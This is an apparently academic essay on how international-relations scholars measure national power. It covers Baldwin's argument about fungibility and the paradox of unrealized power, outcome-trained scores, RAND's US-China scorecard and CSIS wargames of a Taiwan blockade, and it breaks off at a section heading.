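Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) goes further, arguing that the outbreak of war is partly random from any observer's point of view. Wars are costly, so two states that agreed about the likely result could both do better by settling on those terms in advance. In rationalist explanations of this kind, they fight because each is uncertain about something the other knows, such as how long the other's public will support a war. Both sides can already see each other's population, factories and army, and can adjust their demands accordingly. On this account, wars are caused by what the states can't see, and researchers generally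 can't see it either. Gartzke therefore places the outbreak of war "literally in the 'error term'", the part of a statistical model that its variables leave unexplained.

His argument is about why wars start, but it also bears on who wins. If a strong state asks for a lot and a weak state asks for little, they can succeed at similar rates even though the strong state gains far more. A count of wins doesn't show how much each side asked for.

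One way to deal with selection is to model the decision to fight and the fight itself together. Kenkel and Ramsay (2025) do this for alliances in *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions*. In their model, states bargain in a crisis, decide whether to escalate and then decide how much effort to put into the war. Kenkel and Ramsay fit the model to the historical record and use it to simulate contests that never took place, including versions of both world wars in which the United States joined earlier.

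Kenkel and Ramsay also question a basic assumption of resource indices, that allies' resources can be added up. They argue that a coalition's power is not the sum of its members' power, because partners compete with one another and leave the work to others. If two allies each have ten divisions and each sends four because it expects the other to do the rest, the coalition fights with eight divisions, though it would have twenty in an index. The method's weakness is that its results depend on the assumed bargaining game. If governments don't weigh gains and losses as they do in the model, the simulated wars may be wrong even if the model fits past disputes well.

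### Can a score trained on results explain them?

DOE scores come closer to a relational measure than CINC does. Each score describes a pair of states and one kind of outcome, so it has a domain and, roughly, a scope. But it estimates only the chance that A wins if the two fight. It doesn't estimate what B would have done without A's action, so we can't calculate Dahl's M from it. It also doesn't cover what A can get from B without a dispute.

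Using DOE scores to explain why a state won is also circular. Saying that China defeated India in their 1962 border war because it had a higher DOE score would explain very little, since a high score means that states with similar figures have won similar disputes. If the 1962 war was among the cases used to build the score, its result also helped produce the score being used to explain it.

The score can still be useful for prediction. Carroll and Kenkel start from resources, not from a list of past winners, and good results on unseen cases can't come from memorising old ones. The problem arises when someone treats the score as a cause. For example, a researcher might ask whether democracies win more often, holding DOE scores constant. If democracies have tended both to use a lot of energy and to win, the score may already credit some of the democratic advantage to energy use. The estimated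 effect of democracy would then be too small, and the researcher couldn't tell from the score by how much.

A simpler way to use results is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams. It gives each state an ability and sets the chance that A beats B at:

A's ability / (A's ability + B's ability)

The Bradley–Terry model is the capability ratio with ability in place of CINC. Reading the capability ratio as a probability of winning therefore means using a Bradley–Terry model and assuming that CINC is the right measure of ability. *Modeling "Effectiveness" in International Relations* drops that assumption and infers abilities from the outcomes of conflicts. The article uses the model to ask whether democracies are better at winning and whether starting a dispute brings an advantage. Those are sensible uses of the model, but saying that a state won because of its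 high ability would repeat the exercise fallacy, since its ability was inferred from its wins.

Beckley's proxy and Souva's count of military equipment avoid this difficulty because neither uses the results of wars to set a country's score. They can therefore fail a test against those results, so passing one is informative. An analyst can also see why a score has changed. If Souva's measure rises, the country has acquired more or better weapons, whereas a DOE score may change because of an interaction among twelve figures that is hard to describe. A planner deciding whether to buy ships or train more soldiers may therefore find the simpler measures more useful, even though they predict less accurately.

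The learned score is also least reliable where governments most want it. It is estimated from past disputes, most of them between states without nuclear weapons, and must be extrapolated to pairs that have never fought or have not fought for decades. The last large war between the United States and China was in Korea from 1950 to 1953, when China made hardly any steel and had no nuclear weapons. China now makes half the world's steel, but no two heavily armed nuclear powers have fought a war, so there is no data for estimating how much that steel would help China in one.

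## Why do countries with great resources fail to get their way?

When a country with far more resources loses, either it used them badly or the people who rated its power counted the wrong things. Baldwin, who named this the paradox of unrealized power in a 1979 article, argued there mainly for the second explanation. He began with questions that puzzled officials and journalists at the time: how the "greatest power in the world" could lose to what the historian Arthur Schlesinger called "night-riders in black pajamas," how the Arab states could get away with defying the United States, and how a country as small as Israel could have so much influence on American foreign policy.

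### Bad players or the wrong game

Baldwin compares two explanations. The first is that the country failed at conversion, the step from holding resources to getting results. It had what it needed but lacked the skill or the will to use it. Baldwin's phrase for this is "he had the cards but played them poorly", and one example is the claim that the Arabs had the tanks but didn't know how to use them.

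The other explanation blames low fungibility. The country's resources suited one purpose, and it needed them for another. It had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker. (The reverse can happen too. Four twos are nearly unbeatable in poker, and twos are the weakest cards in bridge.)

Baldwin's example is the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship that North Korea captured in January 1968. Planes loaded with nuclear weapons may help to deter a nuclear attack, but they could not help rescue a ship at short notice. In a later chapter, Baldwin says such planes may be "worse than useless" when there is no time to swap the bombs for conventional ones. The United States got the crew back after eleven months by signing a confession, which its negotiator disowned aloud beforehand, but North Korea kept the ship.

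This case does not settle the matter, though, because someone who favours the conversion explanation could say that having no conventional bombs ready was itself a poor use of resources.

### The Sprouts' framework

The fungibility explanation rests on an idea from Harold and Margaret Sprout, two Princeton scholars who supported adding up the "elements of national power" in the 1940s but later rejected that approach. They came to argue that a state's capabilities have meaning only within a policy-contingency framework, which specifies who is trying, or might try, to get whom to do what, when, where and by what means. Figures for territory and population tell us little until we know what the state is attempting and against whom.

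Baldwin uses Guatemala as an example. Anyone estimating its potential power needs to know whether the issue is a border dispute with El Salvador or a trade agreement with the United States. The same army and economy would count for much more in the border dispute.

He also makes a stronger claim, that nothing is a power resource outside some framework, real or imagined. Before the nineteenth century oil was not a power resource, because nobody had a use for it. How much a resource is worth also depends on how the other party responds to it. Guzzini (1993), in *Structural power*, gives the example of Harry Truman telling Stalin at Potsdam in 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon. Stalin feigned indifference, which reduced the bomb's value as a bargaining chip.

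Baldwin thinks naming the purpose first makes prediction easier. We can better judge whether an architect has enough materials if we know whether he is building a birdhouse or a cathedral.

Of all the possible frameworks, analysts need only a fairly small set, covering plausible contests whose outcome is in doubt. With 193 states, there are 37,056 ordered pairs in which one state could try to influence another. Ten kinds of demand and five kinds of means bring the total to about 1.85 million, before counting differences in time or place. The Sprouts accepted that a complete list would run to millions but said that nobody needed one. Analysts can leave out remote contingencies, such as a war between Canada and the United States, and those whose outcome is obvious.

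### Why Baldwin blames the estimate

Baldwin prefers the fungibility explanation partly because the conversion explanation lets analysts blame any failure on clumsy or timid leaders rather than on their own estimate of the country's resources. He imagines an analyst who is baffled that a country rich in smog, two-headed goats and the jawbones of asses has lost a third world war, and who concludes that its leaders must have been unskilled or half-hearted. He thinks people who were puzzled that the United States failed in Vietnam despite its many nuclear weapons and soldiers were making a less absurd version of the same mistake.

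His remedy is to treat skill as one more resource and to include the chance of successful conversion in the original estimate. Suppose an analyst thinks a country has an 80 percent chance of success if its leaders are competent and committed, and 20 percent if they are not. If the analyst thinks the leaders are as likely to be one as the other, the honest forecast is 50 percent:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

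An analyst who gives a country an 80 percent chance of success, then blames its leaders when it fails, has left out the chance that the leaders would perform badly. Over ten similar cases, an analyst who included that chance would expect about five successes. The first analyst would expect eight and, if only five succeeded, would have to explain why so many governments did worse than expected.

Explaining these failures by a lack of skill or will works only if the analyst can judge both before the event. Some evidence is available, such as how an army trains, how its commanders did in earlier wars, and how many casualties a public has tolerated for similar stakes. If the analyst infers skill from the result, the argument is circular.

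Baldwin's other reason is that the conversion explanation leads analysts to look at the wrong party. Suppose A threatens to beat B and B doesn't comply. An analyst who thinks in terms of conversion will look for A's mistake in making the threat, while one who thinks in terms of fungibility is more likely to notice that B is a masochist, so the threat could never have worked.

A government that fails despite great resources should try harder if it is using the right resources badly or timidly, but more effort is wasted if it has the wrong ones. The United States raised its troop numbers in Vietnam from about 184,000 at the end of 1965 to about 536,000 at the end of 1968, which made sense only if it already had the right resources.

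I don't think the two explanations exclude each other, however, and Baldwin's objection to conversion applies only to using it as an excuse after the fact. Armies with similar weapons and similar opponents get different results, often because their skill differs. An analyst who has assessed a country's skill beforehand can reasonably explain its failure by a lack of skill.

### When a resource becomes a liability

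A resource that is useful in one situation may be useless or even harmful in another. Baldwin observes that a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with a nuclear attack would be sure to lose. His more realistic example is that possessing nuclear weapons hinders a country that wants one of its citizens elected Secretary-General of the United Nations.

In Dahl's example, the father had to speak before his son went swimming, but weapons can be a liability even if a country does nothing with them, because other governments respond to what it owns. Baldwin notes that a stockpile that deters one country may start an arms race with another.

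His most important example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear strategy. Some weapons are useful mainly to the side that fires first, for instance because they can destroy the enemy's missiles in their silos but could not survive an attack themselves. A state that builds them gives its rival a reason to fear a surprise attack, and in a crisis the rival may strike first to avoid losing its own missiles. So a state can add to its arsenal and rise in indexes of military strength while becoming less able to deter an attack.

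An index that adds up resources cannot represent the fact that the same weapon may help a country achieve one goal and hinder another, because each additional unit of a resource raises the score. An analyst could give some weapons a negative weight, but the sign would have to change with the goal, so the index would no longer be a single measure of power.

### Preparing for the worst

Baldwin uses the same reasoning against worst-case planning, the idea that a prudent government should prepare for the most dangerous thing its rivals could do and focus less on what they intend. This approach is sensible with money because money is highly fungible. A family that saves for a financial catastrophe can also use those savings to pay a small bill.

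Military and political preparations for one situation can weaken a country in another. Baldwin writes that "the worst may be the enemy of the bad", meaning that preparing for the worst case can leave a country less able to handle milder ones. A country that stores enough food for a seven-year famine will find it harder to refuse when poor countries ask for food aid. One that makes itself self-sufficient loses bargaining strength in trade talks, and one that prepares to dominate the world by force may find it hard to win people over.

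Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. It thinks there is a 1 percent chance of an invasion that would cost it $100 billion and a 30 percent chance of a blockade that would cost it $20 billion. One programme would halve the loss from an invasion, and the other would halve the loss from a blockade.

| | Chance | Loss if it happens | Expected saving from preparing |
|---|---|---|---|
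| Invasion | 1% | $100 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Blockade | 30% | $20 billion | $3 billion |

Preparing for the blockade is the better choice here. If the invasion programme also alarms a neighbour and raises the chance of a blockade from 30 to 40 percent, the expected loss from a blockade rises by $2 billion. That is more than the $0.5 billion the programme saves, so the country ends up worse off than if it had done nothing.

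Baldwin goes too far in concluding that officials who plan for the worst and ignore other countries' intentions are neither wise nor prudent. If an invasion would cost $2 trillion, the programme would save an expected $10 billion, easily enough to justify it even after the alarm it causes. Many governments believe that the worst case they face is the end of their country, and for them a small probability may be enough. Baldwin does show that preparing for the worst doesn't automatically prepare a country for everything else, so planners can't avoid estimating probabilities, including what the other side intends.

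### Knorr, Cline, and Keohane and Nye

Baldwin tested his approach on the leading books on power of the 1970s, including Klaus Knorr's *The Power of Nations*. Knorr distinguished putative power, the means that a state has and can accumulate, from actualized power, the effect it achieves. He thought the target's perceptions and values matter when a state converts putative power into actualized power. Baldwin objected that they already affect whether the state has putative power over the target. If no threat could make B give in, A never had putative power over B, and an analyst who credited A with it made a mistake before any conversion began. Knorr accepted that actualized power varies in scope and domain but did not apply this to putative power.

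Baldwin says Ray Cline's formula, which multiplies a country's material points by ratings of its strategy and will, does the exact opposite of what the Sprouts recommended. The Sprouts took a country's strategy as given and then asked what resources it required. Cline awarded the material points first and only then considered strategy, giving high marks to countries with clear plans to expand their international power. He gave the Soviet Union 0.8 for strategy and the United States 0.3. A country that had planned well to be left alone would therefore lose points for its modest aims. Baldwin says Cline's book does contain a policy-contingency framework, but readers have to work it out because Cline sets out his preferred strategy only near the end.

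Baldwin is gentler with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose *Power and Interdependence* was already sceptical about fungibility. He disagrees with them partly about who should bear the burden of proof. They started from general hypotheses that assume power is fungible and looked for exceptions. Baldwin would start by assuming that each resource works only in particular situations, and ask those who believe otherwise for evidence. He argues that students of international politics often exaggerate fungibility, while hardly anyone exaggerates the importance of context.

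Assuming that power resources don't transfer easily from one area to another is a reasonable default for an analyst advising on a particular dispute. The evidence for resource indices does little to undermine it. The side with more resources won most of the wars and disputes in Beckley's test, but those were all contests of force, so they show that wealth and population help a state fight, not that being able to fight helps it get a trade agreement. Fungibility can also run mostly in one direction. A state can turn money into tanks fairly easily, but it can seldom turn tanks into anything else. Baldwin ranks money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises as relatively fungible, though none of them is nearly as fungible in politics as money is in a market.

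He also questioned Keohane and Nye's claim that, if we ignore costs, the state with superior military force will prevail. He did not think it obvious that American threats of force in 1973 had worked better than the Arab oil embargo. They wrote that military power helped the Soviet Union dominate Eastern Europe. He replied that the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia might have caused resentment that weakened communism there in the long run, though he admitted that they might be right. The events of 1989 fit both views. Communist governments fell across the region within months once it became clear that Soviet troops would not rescue them, so force had been keeping them in place, but two decades of it had won them little support.

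Scholars also disagree about which kind of dependence matters more for power. Keohane and Nye called a country sensitive if outside events hurt it under its present policies, and vulnerable if they would still hurt it after it changed those policies. They expected vulnerability to matter more. Baldwin disagrees, giving the example of a marriage in which the husband would cope better with a divorce than the wife. That gives him an advantage only if divorce is a real possibility. If both are determined to stay together, the advantage goes to whoever can make daily life harder for the other.

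### How fungible is military force?

Art defended the opposite view, that military force is fairly fungible, in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force* (1996). Baldwin replied in *Force, fungibility, and influence* (1999), and Art answered in the same issue of *Security Studies* with *Force and fungibility reconsidered* (1999).

West Germany in the 1960s supports Art's side, because the United States used military protection to win a concession on monetary policy. American troops protected West Germany from the Soviet Union, and Washington linked their presence to German help with the dollar. In March 1967 the president of the German central bank, Karl Blessing, promised in a letter that the bank would not exchange its dollars for American gold.

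France was protected by the same American forces as West Germany, but it exchanged large amounts of dollars for gold in the mid-1960s and left NATO's integrated military command in 1966. Washington could not easily defend West Germany without also defending France, which lies behind it, so it had little protection to withdraw. The American divisions therefore gave Washington leverage over monetary policy with West Germany but almost none with France. I think force was fungible where the target needed it and could lose it, but this doesn't show that force is fungible in general.

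Baldwin also attributes to Art and the realist Kenneth Waltz the claim that a state's resources become more fungible as it acquires more of them. He replies that fungibility concerns what a given amount can be used for. A rich person can buy more things than a poor person, but the rich person's dollar is no more fungible. The claim either confuses quantity with fungibility or depends on a logic that nobody has spelled out.

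Baldwin is right about the word, but the claim may still have some logic. A small state may need its only armoured division to guard the border. A great power with secure borders can station its hundredth division in an ally's territory and ask for something in return, so that division has more available uses. Baldwin could fairly answer that the small state's division could do the same things, but the state would give up more by sending it elsewhere, so the difference lies in what each state can spare. That difference still matters a good deal for predicting which states will try to trade protection for economic favours.

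### Can "the wrong game" excuse any failure?

Baldwin's objection to blaming failures on a lack of skill or will could also apply to his own explanation. Whenever a rich state loses, an analyst can say it had the wrong resources for that contest. If the resources looked right, the analyst can describe the contest more narrowly until they look wrong. An explanation that fits every result is as empty as blaming weak-willed leaders. Guzzini notices a related tendency in Baldwin's work to consider more and more features of the situation in order to assess each attempt at influence exactly.

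As with skill, the solution is for the analyst to write down the framework before the contest, along with which resources should help or hurt and how likely success is. The framework must also be broad enough to cover cases that have not happened yet. For example, "getting a government to give up a territory it regards as its own" covers dozens of cases that could prove the analyst wrong, while "getting Hanoi to accept a divided Vietnam in 1968" covers only one, so no other case could count against it.

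In a later encyclopedia entry, Guzzini says that Baldwin keeps power as a cause but loses the ability to predict, because his analysis may end up covering only particular instances. Baldwin denies this, quoting the political scientist Jack Nagel to argue that a scope or domain can contain a few similar cases or many diverse ones, depending on the analyst's purpose. That answers the objection in principle, but someone still has to choose a class of cases and show that they behave alike, and neither the original article nor the later chapter does that.

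The two explanations predict different patterns, so we can compare them. If results depend on skill and will, the same leaders should do well or badly in most of their contests, and a change of leaders should change the results. If results depend on the match between resources and purpose, the same leaders with the same army should succeed at some tasks and fail at others, and a change of leaders should matter less.

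In 1965 Lyndon Johnson sent troops to the Dominican Republic and Vietnam. More than 20,000 went to the Dominican Republic, where he wanted to prevent a government that might become a second Cuba, and the following year a candidate acceptable to Washington won the election. The president, the army and the year were the same in Vietnam, but the results were very different. Richard Nixon took over the war in 1969 with different advisers and a different strategy, and he did not get a lasting settlement either. Both comparisons favour the fungibility explanation.

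The two interventions are weak evidence, since they differ in many ways and Nixon inherited a public that was tired of the war. Will could also explain part of the difference, because a short operation close to home requires less of it. A study that compared many leaders across many kinds of contest could separate these explanations.

A resource-rich state may also find itself in a game that doesn't suit its resources because its opponents have some say in which game it plays. Guzzini discusses Stephen Krasner's term "meta-power", the ability to change the rules under which states bargain. A state can improve its position by acquiring more of the resources that count or by changing which ones do. Krasner's example is the Third World's attempt to change the institutions in which it dealt with richer countries. A body in which each state has one vote, such as the UN General Assembly, gives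 more weight to the number of states on a side and less to their wealth. The United States and Britain reacted to such efforts by leaving UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency.

### What low fungibility does to balance-of-power theory

Balance-of-power theory holds that states arm or form alliances against whoever threatens to become too strong. Applying it requires knowing which state is strongest overall, but there may be no such state if resources are not fungible. Suppose one state has the best army, another dominates finance and a third controls most of the oil. Each leads in its own kind of contest, and the other states have no way to tell which of the three to balance against. Guzzini concludes that a single international power structure requires either highly fungible resources or one issue that dominates all others, and he finds neither realistic.

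Before Waltz built his theory on an analogy with markets, the French scholar Raymond Aron had argued that politics has no common standard of value like money in economics. Waltz acknowledged the argument but replied that the missing standard is a practical problem in applying the theory, not an obstacle to the theory itself. Guzzini thinks this reply misses Aron's point that the national interest does not play the part in politics that utility plays in economics. Baldwin also disagrees with Waltz, because he regards the lack of a common standard as a real-world constraint that analysts have to live with.

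Realists have a better reply: diplomats do compare states' power. At the Congress of Vienna in 1814 and 1815, for example, a statistical committee counted the inhabitants of the territories that the great powers were dividing, so that they could compare their gains. Guzzini answers that such a measure is a social convention that lasts only as long as the parties accept it. That is true, but a convention can still govern behaviour while it lasts. If governments balance against whoever gains the most inhabitants, a theory that measures power by population will predict what they do, even if population is a poor guide to who would win a war. The analyst would then need to know which measure the governments of the time believed in, and CINC could be the wrong one to use even if it were more accurate than theirs.

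The other way to rescue balance-of-power theory is to limit it to war. Baldwin points out that many who write about the balance of power assume, without saying so, that the capacity to win wars is what matters, and he wants them to state this. A theory about which states could defeat which others in a major war only requires military resources to be reasonably interchangeable within that kind of war. It could still explain why Britain joined coalitions against Napoleon and later against Germany. It would explain much less about who gets their way over trade, money or oil, where many realists have also wanted to use it.

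## How is power assessed for one specific purpose?

Even "the capacity to win wars" is too broad to measure directly, because a war over an island close to a country's coast calls for different forces from one over reefs a thousand kilometres away. The Sprouts' policy-contingency framework tells an analyst what to specify, but not how to get from there to an estimate. One way to do it is:

1. State who wants whom to do what, when, where and by what means.
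2. List the resources on both sides that bear on that attempt, and ignore the rest.
3. Estimate what the target would lose by complying and what it would lose by refusing.
4. Estimate the chance of success and what the attempt would cost the actor.
5. Decide which other contingencies matter, and repeat the exercise for each.

### A worked example

Suppose a large country wants a smaller neighbour to cancel a rival's lease on a naval base within six months. It plans to threaten to stop buying the neighbour's exports. The relevant resources are the large country's purchases, its access to other suppliers and the neighbour's access to other buyers. The large country's tanks aren't relevant, because it isn't threatening to invade.

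The rival pays $300 million a year in rent, which the neighbour would lose by complying. The neighbour sells $4 billion a year to the large country and could sell three-quarters of that elsewhere, so a boycott would cost it $1 billion a year. It pays that price only if the threat is real. Complying is therefore the cheaper choice when:

chance that the threat is real × $1 billion > $300 million

The neighbour should give in if its officials think the chance is above 30 percent. The analyst doesn't know their estimate, but might judge that it lies between 10 and 80 percent, with every value equally likely. The chance that it is above 30 percent is then 50/70, or about 0.71. The neighbour has no reason to give up the rent without the threat, so in Dahl's terms the threat accounts for nearly all of that 0.71.

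If the neighbour refuses, the large country has to carry out its threat and pay $200 million a year more for goods from elsewhere. Since that happens about 29 percent of the time, the expected cost is $57 million a year. It could instead offer $350 million a year in aid, which might work 90 percent of the time. It would pay the aid only if the neighbour accepted, so the expected cost is $315 million a year. The offer is the better choice only if ending the lease is worth more than about $1.4 billion a year to the large country.

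Baldwin (2000), in *Success and Failure in Foreign Policy*, insists on comparing an instrument's success rate with those of the alternatives. He cites an estimate that economic sanctions succeed 35 percent of the time, which people usually call low. In baseball, a batting average of .350 is excellent, and we know that because we know how other batters do. Nobody had comparable figures for diplomacy, propaganda or military force. Baldwin concludes that one instrument's success rate, taken alone, gives a government no guidance on whether to use that instrument.

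The single figure of 0.71 also simplifies what success means. The neighbour might keep the lease but ban the rival's submarines, which would be a partial success. Governments usually want several things at once. Baldwin points out that in 1991 the United States wanted to get Iraq out of Kuwait, keep Israel out of the war and discourage other would-be aggressors. A full assessment would estimate the chance of each outcome.

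### Choosing the contingencies

Now suppose the analyst has estimated the chances of success for two invented countries, A and B, each making the same three attempts.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a neighbour to cancel a rival's lease | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Keeping a distant shipping lane open | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Winning a trade concession from a large economy | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.47 | 0.53 |
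| Average with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

B is ahead if the three contingencies have equal weight. A takes the lead once the lease has a weight of about 0.43, if the other two share the rest equally. Ranking the two countries therefore requires a judgment about how much each contingency matters, even if no one makes it deliberately. As with CINC, the ranking is the same whatever the weights only if one country is ahead on every contingency.

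The weights should reflect how likely each contingency is and how much is at stake in it. But likelihood depends partly on what opponents choose to do. If A's rivals know that A nearly always wins disputes with its neighbours, they will avoid such disputes and interfere with its shipping instead. A's worst score, 0.2, then matters more than its best, while B never scores below 0.5.

### The same two militaries in two places

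*The U.S.-China Military Scorecard* (Heginbotham, Nixon et al., 2015), a RAND study, compared American and Chinese forces in ten areas, including attacks on air bases, air superiority, attacks on ships and the survival of nuclear weapons. It covered two scenarios, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, about 160 km from the Chinese coast, and a campaign over the Spratly Islands, about 940 km away. It used the same methods for 1996, 2003, 2010 and a projected 2017, changing only each side's forces. The results are too old to reveal much about today's balance, but they show how much the scenario can matter.

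For example, Heginbotham and his colleagues modelled how long American air attacks could keep Chinese runways closed during the first week of a war. They estimated that attacks could close runways opposite Taiwan for an average of eight hours in 1996 and two to three days by 2010. American aircraft could close all the relevant bases opposite the Spratlys for the whole week in every year studied. China had 40 air bases within unrefuelled fighter range of Taiwan and fewer within reach of the Spratlys, so the same American weapons had fewer targets to cover in a Spratlys conflict.

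The air battle, too, was harder for the United States over Taiwan than over the Spratlys. In the 2017 projection for Taiwan, the United States probably could not have found enough bases for the fighters it needed to win within seven days. The Spratlys required about half as many fighters. Heginbotham and colleagues concluded that China was nowhere near matching the United States overall but didn't need to match it to dominate the area near its coast.

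Their nuclear comparison shows that counting weapons can reveal little about power for a particular purpose. They projected that in 2017 the United States would still have at least thirteen times as many warheads as China. But China's ability to deter an attack depends on how many of its weapons would survive one. In their models, only a handful might have survived an American first strike in 2003. By 2010 enough would have survived that no foreign leader could be confident of disarming China.

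According to the study, China would need an advantage in nearly all ten areas at once to take Taiwan, while the United States could defend the island with an advantage in only a few. Counting how many areas each side led in would therefore be a mistake. The study measures what the forces could do to each other, but it doesn't estimate whether Washington would choose to fight or how many losses would make Beijing stop. Those are the relational questions a government would most like to answer.

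### Wargaming a blockade

A wargame includes some of those decisions. Teams play the opposing governments, and rules or computer models determine the results of their moves. *Report Launch* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes 26 runs of a wargame about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. One of the game's three organisers, Eric Heginbotham, had also led the RAND study.

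The game starts in 2028, when Chinese coast guard and militia vessels seize merchant ships bound for Taiwan. The organisers varied how far each side would go. China could stop at boarding ships or go as far as attacking American forces and Japan. Taiwan could face the blockade alone, or the United States could escort convoys or strike the Chinese mainland. In most games the organisers fixed these levels of escalation, but in five the teams chose their own, and some of those teams found a way to stop the escalation.

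One model estimated how many merchant ships were available, another estimated how many got through, and a third estimated how their cargo affected Taiwan's economy, especially its electricity supply. After each simulated week, the players saw the results and made new decisions, for up to 20 weeks.

In *Lights Out?*, Cancian and Heginbotham use games to assess a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. If nothing got through, Taiwan ran out of coal in week nine and its electricity production fell to 20 percent of normal, enough only for emergency services. In one game, China attacked ships offshore while the United States and Taiwan escorted convoys. Electricity fell to 35 percent and then recovered fully, but Taiwan and the United States lost more than a hundred merchant ships, and each side lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships. Cancian and Heginbotham conclude that a blockade would not be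 a low-risk option for Beijing, because the pressure to escalate is hard to contain.

The resources that mattered most were fuel stocks, power stations and ships, particularly the specialised tankers that carry liquefied natural gas. CINC includes none of these. It counts energy consumption as a strength, but in a blockade Taiwan's consumption of imported energy is its main weakness.

Preparing for one kind of Chinese attack may also do little against another. At the launch, Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities said that analysts had long advised Taiwan to follow a "porcupine strategy" against invasion, which relies on weapons such as mines and mobile missiles. She pointed out that these are not the weapons Taiwan would need in a blockade. In 2023, CSIS had published a separate game about an invasion, which it ran 24 times, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Wang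 wrote in a *South China Morning Post* report on that game that China was unlikely to take the island but that the United States might win only a "pyrrhic victory".

Wargames can't supply the probabilities that the five-step procedure requires. If Taiwan had held out in 20 of the 26 blockade games, that wouldn't mean its chance of doing so was 77 percent, because the organisers chose how many times to play each version. Results also vary between organisers. *Red Dragon Rising* (2024), a review by the Center for International Maritime Security of Taiwan wargames held between 2016 and 2023, found results ranging from a quick Taiwanese surrender to a bloody Chinese failure. The American and Taiwanese chances got worse over the period, which probably reflects China's military growth, but some of the spread presumably comes from the designers' assumptions. Running one game many times and changing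 one assumption at a time, as CSIS did, at least shows which assumptions the result depends on.

### Four questions about an issue area

Kitchen suggests starting with a whole issue area, such as finance or sea power, before turning to particular contests. He asks four questions about the area, which can be illustrated with international payments. The United States is strong there because so many payments are made in dollars and pass through banks that it regulates.

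One question is how the thing being counted produces power. The number of dollar payments shows how much business passes through the American system, but the United States gets power from this by being able to cut foreign banks off from the system. Another question is what kind of advantage matters. Ranking first may be enough, the size of the lead may matter, or the leader may gain power far out of proportion to its share. Dollar payments are closer to the third case, because each bank that uses dollars makes them more useful to other banks.

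Kitchen also asks which statistic fits, such as a total, a share or an amount per person. The dollar's share of payments is probably a better measure than the total, which rises with world trade even if people are moving to other currencies. Finally, he asks whether the data are good enough, and complains that analysts often start from whatever data they can get and work backwards. In payments, the transactions most likely to be missing are those arranged to avoid American banks, which an analyst of American power most needs to see.

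The answers show where an advantage lies, but not how others would respond if it were used. Kitchen argues that policymakers often understand their position well enough but misjudge what they can do with it, because they underestimate an opponent's will and inventiveness. He therefore recommends simulations, including wargames, especially ones that people play repeatedly. A strong but distracted country may win the first round and then lose interest, while a weaker one that cares more keeps trying. Countries may also respond to pressure by changing the system itself. For example, American penalties on foreigners who deal with sanctioned countries have led to calls for payment systems that don't use the dollar.

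Simulation suits this case, though the players are rarely the people whose reactions matter. An American expert playing Xi Jinping can show what a clever opponent might do, but that is much weaker evidence of what Xi would do.

### How long is the contest?

The length of time an assessment covers can also change the answer. Drezner (2019), in *Power*, argues that scholars disagree about power partly because they make different unstated assumptions about time. In a crisis lasting days, a government can use only what it already has. Over years it can turn money into ships, and over decades it may change what other countries want. An analyst therefore has to count more things as power when assessing a longer period.

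RAND's ratings mostly covered the first three weeks of a war. Heginbotham and his colleagues thought the United States would probably win a long war almost anywhere in the region, even where China might control the sea and air at first. An analyst could therefore call either country stronger around Taiwan in 2017, depending on how long a war they assumed. More time doesn't always help the richer side, though. In the blockade game with no cargo, the worst of Taiwan's electricity shortage began in week nine, so a three-week assessment would have missed it.

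Drezner identifies a further assumption, about whether using power today leaves a country with more or less of it later. Realists expect less, because other states will balance against it. Liberals think a powerful state can gain more power by building institutions whose rules continue to favour it. This matters to an analyst of sanctions because a threat that works this year may also persuade the target to find other customers before the next threat.

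### What the method costs

RAND needed fourteen authors and about 430 pages to compare one pair of countries in two places. Nobody could do that for every pair of states since 1816, so historians of war still need an index such as CINC.

The method also relies heavily on judgement, whereas two analysts who use CINC will at least get the same number. In the naval base example, the chance of success was 0.71 because the analyst thought the neighbour's officials put the chance of a boycott between 10 and 80 percent. Nobody outside the neighbour's government can observe what its officials believe, and if the range were 0 to 50 percent, the chance of success would fall to 0.4.

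With the step-by-step method, however, two analysts who disagree can identify the step they disagree on. Trade data might settle a disagreement about how easily the neighbour could sell its exports elsewhere. If the analysts disagree about what the neighbour's officials believe, they can report both estimates.

The method does not show whether a government is stronger than its rival overall, yet the government has one defence budget to divide, so it has to weigh the contingencies against each other. Whoever commissions an assessment may prefer contingencies that make its own forces look important. The US Air Force paid for the RAND study, which considered two contingencies where air power matters a great deal. RAND says that it did the analysis independently, and some of its recommendations were ones an air force would not welcome, such as considering faster cuts to older fighter aircraft.

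## Can influence over others be measured directly?

RAND's models and the CSIS blockade games mostly estimated what armed forces could do to each other, but other researchers have tried to measure influence itself. Hart's *Three approaches to the measurement of power in international relations* (1976) divides measures of power into control over resources, control over actors, and control over events and outcomes. CINC belongs to the resource approach, and Dahl's comparison of what B does with and without A's action measures control over an actor. An analyst who studies control over outcomes asks how far A can make events turn out as it wants, and doesn't have to identify a B.

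For example, the oil exporters in OPEC roughly quadrupled the price of oil between October 1973 and January 1974. Brazil had to pay more without OPEC having to demand anything of it, and no exporter could have raised the price so far alone. Hart prefers the outcomes approach partly because he thinks it is the only one that allows for interdependence and collective action. But an actor can also like an outcome it had no part in. Norway gained from the higher price because it had just begun producing oil in the North Sea, and an analyst who checked only who gained would wrongly conclude that Norway had power over the price.

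The sociologist James Coleman worked out one way to put numbers on control over events. In his model, an actor's power is the value of the events it controls, and an event is more valuable if powerful actors care about it. Suppose state A controls a canal and state B controls a loan fund. A's interest is 20 percent in the canal and 80 percent in the loans, while B's is 60 percent in the canal and 40 percent in the loans. Then:

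A's power = value of the canal = 0.2 × A's power + 0.6 × B's power

If the two states' power adds up to 1, A has 0.43 and B has 0.57, because A cares more about the loans than B does about the canal. If B found another route for its ships and its interest in the canal fell to 20 percent, A's power would fall to 0.2, although it would still own the same canal. The model captures this change, which a count of canals would miss, but it needs figures for every state's interests, which nobody has for most international events. Researchers have mostly measured the ties between countries instead.

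### The Asia Power Index

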